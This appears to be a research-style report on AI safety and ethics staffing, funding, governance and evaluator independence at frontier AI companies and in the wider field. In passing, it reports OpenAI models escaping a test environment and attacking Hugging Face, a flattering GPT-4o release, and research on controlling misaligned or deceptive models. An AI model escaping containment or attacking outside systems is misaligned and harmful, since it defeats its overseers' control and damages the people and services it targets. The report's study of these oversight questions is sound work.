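Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts OpenAI's total staff that month at about 4,500 and Anthropic's at about 1,500. So about 4.4% of OpenAI's employees worked on safety. The company planned to grow to 8,000 people by the end of the year and would have to hire more than 150 safety staff to keep that share. Both websites are weak sources, but the companies don't seem to publish their own counts.

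### Who counts as safety staff?

Mentat points out that Olson's count has no definition of a safety job. A count can include any or all of the following: alignment researchers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff.

Counting only staff who work on AGI safety gives a much smaller number. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. LongtermWiki, an online reference site, puts the loss at 14 people out of about 30, which leaves about 16. OpenAI may have hired many safety staff between then and March 2026, but the jump from 16 to 200 probably comes mostly from counting different jobs.

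September 2025 estimates that counted only full-time technical safety researchers were also low, at about 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. They relied partly on the companies' published research, so they probably missed people who spend only some of their time on safety.

Product teams also do safety work. If an engineer who builds filters moves from the safety team to the ChatGPT team, the count of safety staff falls by one even if she keeps building the same filters. A company could also raise its count by including the security staff who protect its models from theft. Content moderators often work for contractors, so they may not appear in a company's staff total.

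### Teams that companies closed

Several companies have closed or broken up teams with ethics or safety in their remit:

- March 2023: Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.
- November 2023: Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products.
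- May 2024: OpenAI closed Superalignment, the team it had set up ten months earlier to work out how to control AI that is smarter than people.
- October 2024: OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems.
- February 2026: OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a team created in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees moved to other teams.

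OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Even the full amount would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips. Fortune reported that the team never received what it was promised. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, complained that computing power and other resources had gone to product teams, according to a Chinese article about safety teams, *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026).

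Members of a closed team may carry on their work elsewhere, but they lose a shared budget and a manager whose job is to argue for them. They also have to win over new colleagues, which Ali's interviewees found hard after every reorganisation.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader.

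In WIRED, Zeff quotes the reasons that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave staff. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. That is a good reason, if a limited one. Ethics workers have long complained that product teams consult them so late that a serious change would delay the launch.

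Critics object to the chain of command. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter post, points out that safety teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. If a safety test threatens a launch date, the dispute goes to an executive who is also responsible for research progress. 苗 argues that as long as safety is a cost and products bring in the profit, companies will consult safety staff but won't let them decide.

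Both sides could be right. Joining a project early helps safety staff fix problems everyone wants fixed, but who they report to matters when they and the research chief want different things.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team judged whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders of its research on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

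The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that nobody disputes the basic arrangement, in which different senior staff handle different dangers. It also gives the case for this arrangement, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and that specialists who sit with the engineers know the models better. The drawback is that each specialist sees only part of the risk. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself might worry neither specialist much, although the combination could be dangerous.

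In early August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached the level the company calls critical. So somebody at OpenAI could still delay a launch after the reorganisation, though the company hasn't said who made the decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by mid-September, so if that was the same model, the delay lasted only a few weeks.

Other senior people left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed for less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. But The Next Web cites a count of 12 executives who had left OpenAI that year, including business leaders, so the departures weren't only about safety.

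### What company researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. For most comparisons, they split the credit for each paper among institutions by how many of its authors worked at each.

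By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Safety thus looks much bigger in companies' publications than in their staff numbers, partly because most employees don't write papers, and probably also because companies keep secret much of their research on making models more capable.

The companies' safety research concentrated on work before release, especially alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on areas that are risky after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of all generative AI papers from the companies covered these areas. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, so companies aren't solely responsible for this gap.

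The two groups differ more on particular topics. The universities produced 53 papers on misinformation (about 1.5% of their output) and the companies produced 8 (about 0.5%). On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the universities produced 28 papers (about 0.8%) and the companies 24 (about 1.6%). Compared with the universities, the companies therefore gave more of their attention to mistakes that annoy paying customers and less to a harm that often falls on other people. This fits the economic models well, although the numbers are small and a keyword search misses papers that use different words.

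Six company papers and 16 university papers were about flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour, and none covered addiction or attachment to chatbots. Companies may study these things privately, since they have the records of what users do. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies also have the least reason to publish what they find, because it could hurt sales or help someone sue. The researchers also blame the belief, common among people who worry about catastrophes, that the main danger lies in the model itself and not in how people use it.

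Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training models with better human feedback | 39% |
| Interpreting what happens inside a model | 24% |
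| Making models reliable in unusual situations | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Building small deceptive models in order to study them | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0% |
| Containing a model that may be misaligned | 0% |

The other four topics, including honesty and making a model forget dangerous knowledge, account for 3% or 4% each. Delaney and colleagues left out research on systems already in use, so their results can't confirm that companies neglect it.

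They also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback meets these criteria well because it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Building a deceptive model on purpose could alarm the public and give a court evidence that the company knew about a danger. When several companies' AI systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no company has a strong reason to study such accidents.

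Incentives don't explain everything, though. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on deceptive models, even though it was one of the least commercially attractive topics on the list. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do more work on containing misaligned models if outsiders showed it was promising.

### Who can say no?

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision. The testers who thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off had even less power, and OpenAI released it despite their concerns.

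The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and one of the foundation's committees can overrule the company's executives on safety. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay releasing a model until it was safer. He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. The foundation also appoints the company's directors, but when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, almost the same people sat on both boards.

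OpenAI's non-profit board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale. The board had the legal right to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff.

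Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that chooses most of the directors. The trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but does little to restrain the founders if they want the same.

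Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance in general, not to AI safety. Choosing directors is a slow way to stop a launch. A trustee who learned on Friday that a dangerous model was due out on Monday would have to persuade the existing directors, because there would be no time to replace them.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the shareholder votes. According to 苗, DeepMind has one team that makes current Gemini models safer and another that studies the dangers of more advanced AI. Keeping the second team away from current products probably protects its research from launch deadlines, but may also give it less influence over what Google releases.

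### The power of scarce researchers

Some researchers have influence even without a committee, because their employer would struggle to replace them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

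OpenAI's researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman also dropped plans to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that favours light regulation and that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI says its policy positions depend mainly on how quickly its technology is advancing. Curi adds that executives had adapted to public anger about AI, so the company may already have been changing its position when the researchers pressed it.

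Even so, this is more than Google's employees achieved in 2020, when thousands of signatures didn't get Timnit Gebru her job back. OpenAI's employees may have had more influence because rivals would gladly hire the people who were complaining. Someone who audits loan models for bias can't make the same threat to leave, so this kind of pressure will tend to favour whatever the best-paid researchers care about. It may also weaken as AI models do more of the research.

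Companies also have limits on what they will tolerate. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It said they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting secrets, discouraging dissent or both.

### What resignations reveal

A researcher who can't change a company's decision can still leave and explain why. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman later gave a milder explanation for such departures, saying that his "vibes" were a poor match for much traditional AI safety work (The Decoder, *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*).

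Anthropic has also lost people over safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote about constant pressure to set aside what matters most. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

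An article in Lawfare argued that the 2024 resignations were themselves evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety work. Since the company had the best models to study and plenty of money, the argument went, a researcher who cared about safety would leave only if that was clear. This goes too far, at least for Leike. He soon built a similar team at Anthropic, so he gave up little by moving, and he now works for a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure is better evidence because he was willing to lose $2 million in shares to speak freely.

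Curi reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns, which also makes his case stronger than most. But satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying, so the public may get too bleak a picture. Resignations can also make a company less careful, since the people most willing to object leave first.

### Can employees speak freely?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped them. The next month, 13 people, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Platformer complained that the group gave few details. Such agreements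 would explain the lack of detail, but without it the warnings are hard to check.

Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. According to LongtermWiki, three Republicans and three Democrats backed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act when it was introduced in Congress in May 2025.

California's SB 53 already forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These rules would not help an employee who found that a chatbot was making lonely people dependent on it. Older whistleblower laws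 mostly protect people who report something illegal, and much of what worries ethics and safety staff is still legal.

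## How much money and staff does the work have outside AI companies?

A researcher who resigns from an AI company over safety can continue the work only if someone else funds it. In 2025, about 1,000 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety outside the frontier companies, mostly at non-profits, universities and government institutes. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI ethics.

### Counting the staff

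*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the whole AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, with two half-time researchers counting as one FTE. About 600 were in technical research and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same writer estimated a total of about 400 for 2022.

The writer used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations, a few of which have closed. The other list has 45, or 49 in another version. The UK AI Security Institute is the largest employer, with 75 FTEs across both lists. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta account for about 110 FTEs, and the total without them is about 1,000.

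MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, commissioned a fuller census in spring 2026. The contractor tried to find every organisation in the field and estimate each one's staff and annual spending. MATS planned to publish the results later that year but doesn't seem to have done so yet.

The contractor did publish some personal observations, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, which help explain why such counts go wrong. People who fund several organisations often get a title at each, so a census can count the same person three or four times. Contractors may not be counted at all. Some organisations also devote only part of their work to AI. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, spends an estimated 10% to 25% of its money and effort on AI risk.

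Compared with the notes, the 2025 count is too high in some places and too low in others. It lists ten staff at the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that has none according to the notes. The 45-organisation list leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group with 34 employees. The technical list includes the non-profit Apart Research twice. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed at 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was about governing the most advanced AI.

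Lists of safety organisations probably miss the most people in universities, where many do safety research without belonging to such an organisation. Researchers had a language model sort the papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, and it classed 999 as AI safety. They found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only about 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could get. The sorting was rough, and the researchers probably missed some links. Still, a list of safety organisations apparently leaves out most of the people who publish safety research, although many of them also work on other things.

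Trainees make the total even harder to estimate, because a count could reasonably include or exclude them. The Centre for the Governance of AI increased its research team from 11 to 17 people in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Another 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship, and their time was equivalent to about 18 full-time staff over the year, slightly more than the size of the research team.

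### Who pays

The largest private funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

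Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The speed of this growth was hard to predict. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. The organisation's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

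A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The two grants add about $138 million to the year's commitments, but if Coefficient Giving pays in equal yearly instalments, the groups will receive about $58 million in the first year.

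Other funders are much smaller. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, covers eleven funders, including Coefficient Giving. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. The bulletin also lists Coefficient Giving's 2025 total as $400 million, about $50 million above the organisation's own figure, though the two figures may cover different grants.

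The 2026 total includes some bold guesses. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, accounts for $350 million of it. The bulletin got that number by doubling what Longview appeared to have directed in the first half of the year. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation.

Governments pay for some of the work directly. The UK AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. It also leads the Alignment Project, a grant programme that began in July 2025 with £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. The project's backers include other governments, charities and AI companies. The American equivalent of the Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress first funded its predecessor in 2024, allowing up to $10 million.

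Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also fund independent research jointly. In October 2023, they and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, together promising it more than $10 million.

| Source of money | Latest figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | Commitments, some lasting several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m in 2025 | Donations it directed |
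| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m in 2025; $20m–$40m planned for 2026 | Grants |
| Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m in 2025 | An announced grant programme |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing for AI safety in 2025; perhaps $250m in 2026 | An outside estimate |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66m a year | Government budget |
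| Alignment Project | £27m since July 2025 | Pledges for grants |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10m in 2024 | Money Congress allowed for its predecessor |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m in 2023 | Initial pledges |

Adding up these rows wouldn't give a reliable total. They mix payments with promises and cover different years, and the sum could count some money twice because Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project. A more reliable method would be to count the money at the organisations that finally spend it, which is roughly what the MATS census set out to do.

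### How one institute is financed

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, secured over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. When it announced them in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it had 15 researchers and planned to use the money to grow to more than 30, open a governance team and train at least 20 fellows a year. It named five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, and described its funding as diversified.

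In September 2025 one of those supporters, Coefficient Giving, recommended a $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI, according to a copy of the grant notice in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The $30 million presumably includes this grant, which would mean that about 95% of the money came from one funder. The grant covers three years, so it provides about $9.6 million a year.

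Adding donors' giving to institutes' income counts some money twice. For example, the same $28.7 million can appear in Coefficient Giving's total for 2025, in FAR.AI's total for 2025 and in FAR.AI's spending until 2028.

An institute that depends this heavily on one donor is vulnerable if the donor changes its priorities. But a dominant donor can also fund staff for several years, which is hard to do with a series of small grants.

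### The money for AI ethics

No reliable total exists for the money or staff in AI ethics. Safety funders keep lists of one another and of the groups they support, while ethics researchers are spread across law schools, sociology departments, unions, civil rights groups and newsrooms, and often work on other subjects as well as AI.

The largest dedicated programme is probably Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in October 2025, promising $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The foundations may have intended to give some of that money to similar causes anyway.

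In September 2026, Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invited American non-profits to apply for $10 million in grants for projects led by the people AI affects. The projects must deal with education, work and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture, and the call particularly encourages applications from students, teachers and workers. It could cover both a union's effort to gain a say in how an employer uses AI to monitor staff, which would be AI ethics in the usual sense, and a museum's project to build its own AI guide, which might not be.

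University centres are even harder to count. In 2019 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave Oxford £150 million for a humanities building that now houses its Institute for Ethics in AI. The building also has a concert hall, so only part of the gift counts as ethics funding, and there is no obvious way to work out how much. In 2023 the British government's research funder put £31 million into a programme called Responsible AI UK, which funds useful AI systems as well as research on their harms.

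Civil society groups tend to be small. The 2025 safety count includes 15 FTEs each from the AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, although both mostly study AI's current effects on society. Adding an ethics count to the safety count would therefore count some people twice. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was more than 40 times as large.

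Comparing two start-up grants made five years apart is crude and doesn't show either field's total funding. But a researcher who wants to study deceptive models can now apply to several funders that specialise in such work, while one who wants to study wage theft by an algorithm has to persuade a foundation that also funds unrelated causes, such as theatres and schools.

### New money from company shares

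The OpenAI Foundation could pay for all the work described so far many times over. At the end of 2025 it held shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares) worth about $167 billion, more than any other American charity has. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) takes that figure from a tax filing obtained by the New York Times. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.02% of its assets. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved another $1 billion and paid out several hundred million.

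Little of this is clearly safety funding. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its name for reducing the risks of AI. It hasn't said how quickly it will pay, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people as well as the safety of AI models. In October 2026 the foundation also gave $50 million to 163 community groups, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Much of that money will help arts organisations, local newspapers and social services explore what AI can do for them, rather than fund safety work.

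Anthropic's stock market listing created an even larger pool. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates it into three parts:

- Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a company called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, by TechCrunch's estimate, and Anthropic will add up to three shares for each one an employee gives.
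- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price.

The first two parts were worth about $144 billion at that day's share price, down $12 billion in four days. The value of the founders' pledge has changed even more. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued all the founders' stock at about $99 billion, using the latest private price. Their pledge rose in value by more than $30 billion in a month without any new promises.

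The founders can also change their minds. Anthropic calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus. The founders haven't decided when to give, how much, or to whom, and they may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell their shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. An employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund, an account for future charitable gifts, has no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

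Nobody has said how much of this money will go to AI safety or ethics. When Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, it ruled out lobbying and political donations but gave few details about what the fund would support (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, 2026). The charities now preparing for donations include groups that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

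But even if only 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide $144 million a year, about four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. At 10%, the yearly amount would exceed Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026. Much of the outside field would then depend on the share price of a company it is supposed to watch. It already does to some extent, because Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson says they moved that stake to a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally.

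### How small is it next to the industry?

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* has a summary that puts AI safety funding at $150 million to $400 million a year. Goldman Sachs puts all AI investment worldwide in 2026, including buildings, at about $1 trillion. Together, these figures imply that the world would invest between $2,500 and $6,700 in AI for every dollar it spends on safety. The same summary gives the often-repeated ratio of $10,000 spent on making AI more capable for every dollar spent on safety. With the summary's own safety figures, that ratio would require capabilities spending of $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year, which is more than Goldman Sachs's figure for all AI investment.

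Other choices give very different answers:

| Safety side | Industry side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's expected commitments in 2026 ($1bn) | Worldwide AI investment in 2026 ($1tn) | 1 to 1,000 |
| Expected giving by the funders in the bulletin in 2026 ($1.8bn) | Worldwide AI investment in 2026 ($1tn) | About 1 to 560 |
| The same $1.8bn | OpenAI's sales at their November 2026 rate ($50bn a year) | About 1 to 28 |
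| Safety staff outside frontier companies in 2025 (about 1,000 FTEs) | All staff at four frontier companies in March 2026 (over 11,000) | About 1 to 11 |

None of these ratios is accurate. The $1 trillion pays for research, but also for data centres that will serve customers for years. Comparing spending on safety research with spending on capability research would be fairer, but companies don't publish separate budgets for either. The 11,000 employees in the staff ratio include salespeople and lawyers but exclude everyone who builds chips.

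The safety figures also leave out companies' own spending, which could be more than all the outside money. If a company spent $10 billion a year on the computing power to run its models, and safety filters accounted for 1% of that, the filters alone would cost $100 million a year. That is almost three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, though the company might count the filters as part of the product.

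The outside field is small by all these measures, but a ratio can't show whether it is too small. A power station costs far more than its safety inspectors, and that alone is no reason to hire more of them. It makes more sense to ask what another dollar would achieve. The economist Charles Jones takes this approach and concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk could be justified. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion, more than 150 times the bulletin's total for 2026.

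Jones's answer depends on the money reducing the risk, and a field this size couldn't absorb $300 billion. Coefficient Giving already finds that its main limit is its own staff's time. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving is trying to expand them before the money from company shares arrives.

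## How independent are outside researchers and evaluators?

Many outside researchers live on money from people who invested in AI companies, and some can't do their work at all without a company's permission. "Independent" can therefore mean several things, and an outsider can check each of them separately:

1. Who pays for the work?
2. Who grants access to the models and records, and can they take it back?
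3. Who decides what the researchers may publish?
4. Who is likely to employ the researchers next?
5. What investments do the donors hold?

Someone who does badly on all five may still do honest work. But the public can't directly check a researcher's motives, so it has to judge by where pressure could come from.

### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) used public information such as CVs to trace the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who worked on AI ethics and had traceable funding, 19 (58%) had received money from a large technology company. Including past jobs at such companies and funding during graduate school raised the number to 32 (97%).

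These are four rich universities with close links to industry, and the sample leaves out the lawyers, philosophers and sociologists who do much of the work on AI ethics. It also counts a professor who once won a small award the same as one whose laboratory depends on company money. So 58% is a poor estimate for the whole field, but it does show that taking company money was normal in some of the most influential departments.

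Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with what American cigarette companies did after scientists linked smoking to cancer. In 1954 the companies promised in newspaper advertisements to support research on smoking and health, and set up a committee that gave grants to academics. The grants made the companies look responsible, drew attention to other possible causes of disease, and helped the companies find scientists who would speak up for them. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' grants can do much the same, and can also influence a university's decisions.

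The comparison with tobacco companies fits AI companies' methods better than their motives. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which show that the companies meant to create doubt about the harms of smoking. Nobody has a comparable archive for AI companies. AI companies also need much of the research they fund to be right because they want to build on it, whereas cigarette companies had little use for accurate research on lung cancer.

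A professor who takes no company money may still need a company's models and computers. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024 came from companies, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*.

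Direct funding looks rarer when researchers count papers instead of people. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. A professor with one company grant and five public ones would count toward Abdalla and Abdalla's 58%, but most of her papers might not count toward this 11%. She could also replace the company grant if she lost it, but she would have no other source for the company's training records.

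### What drug research suggests

The best evidence on whether a sponsor's money changes results comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that grouped studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. For side effects, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship mattered.

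The sponsored studies did as well as the others or better on the usual checks of quality, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the real drug. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks miss the bias. For example, a company can test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and every trial that does appear will look well run.

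AI evaluators decide how hard to push a model to reveal a dangerous ability, which other models to compare it with, and whether a worrying result is only noise. An evaluator who hopes the company will invite her back could make each choice slightly in the company's favour without writing anything false.

But drug studies can't prove that this happens in AI. Manufacturers may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which would explain part of the difference. Most company-funded AI research at universities doesn't test the sponsor's product. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would give the same model to evaluators with and without ties to its developer and compare their findings.

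### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models' alignment and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and named METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most capable AI agents.

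Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analyses.

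Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Two months later the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had chosen its assessors well but that the agreements gave them less than employee-level access.

The right to publish matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that a competent evaluator misses 30% of the time. A company hires three evaluators, who work separately, and publishes only the report it likes best. The chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the company will usually have a report without the flaw to publish. If all three can publish, readers have a 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, chance of learning about the flaw.

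### METR's money

The newsletter writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away.

METR's funding is fairly independent of AI companies. It takes no money from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. That policy is stricter than the one at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from people who work at AI companies.

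METR does accept free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product, so free ones are worth a lot of money. But free access for an evaluation needn't be a favour. Fortune (2026) reports that under the EU's code of practice, companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give it to outside evaluators. METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, however, and those are more like a grant.

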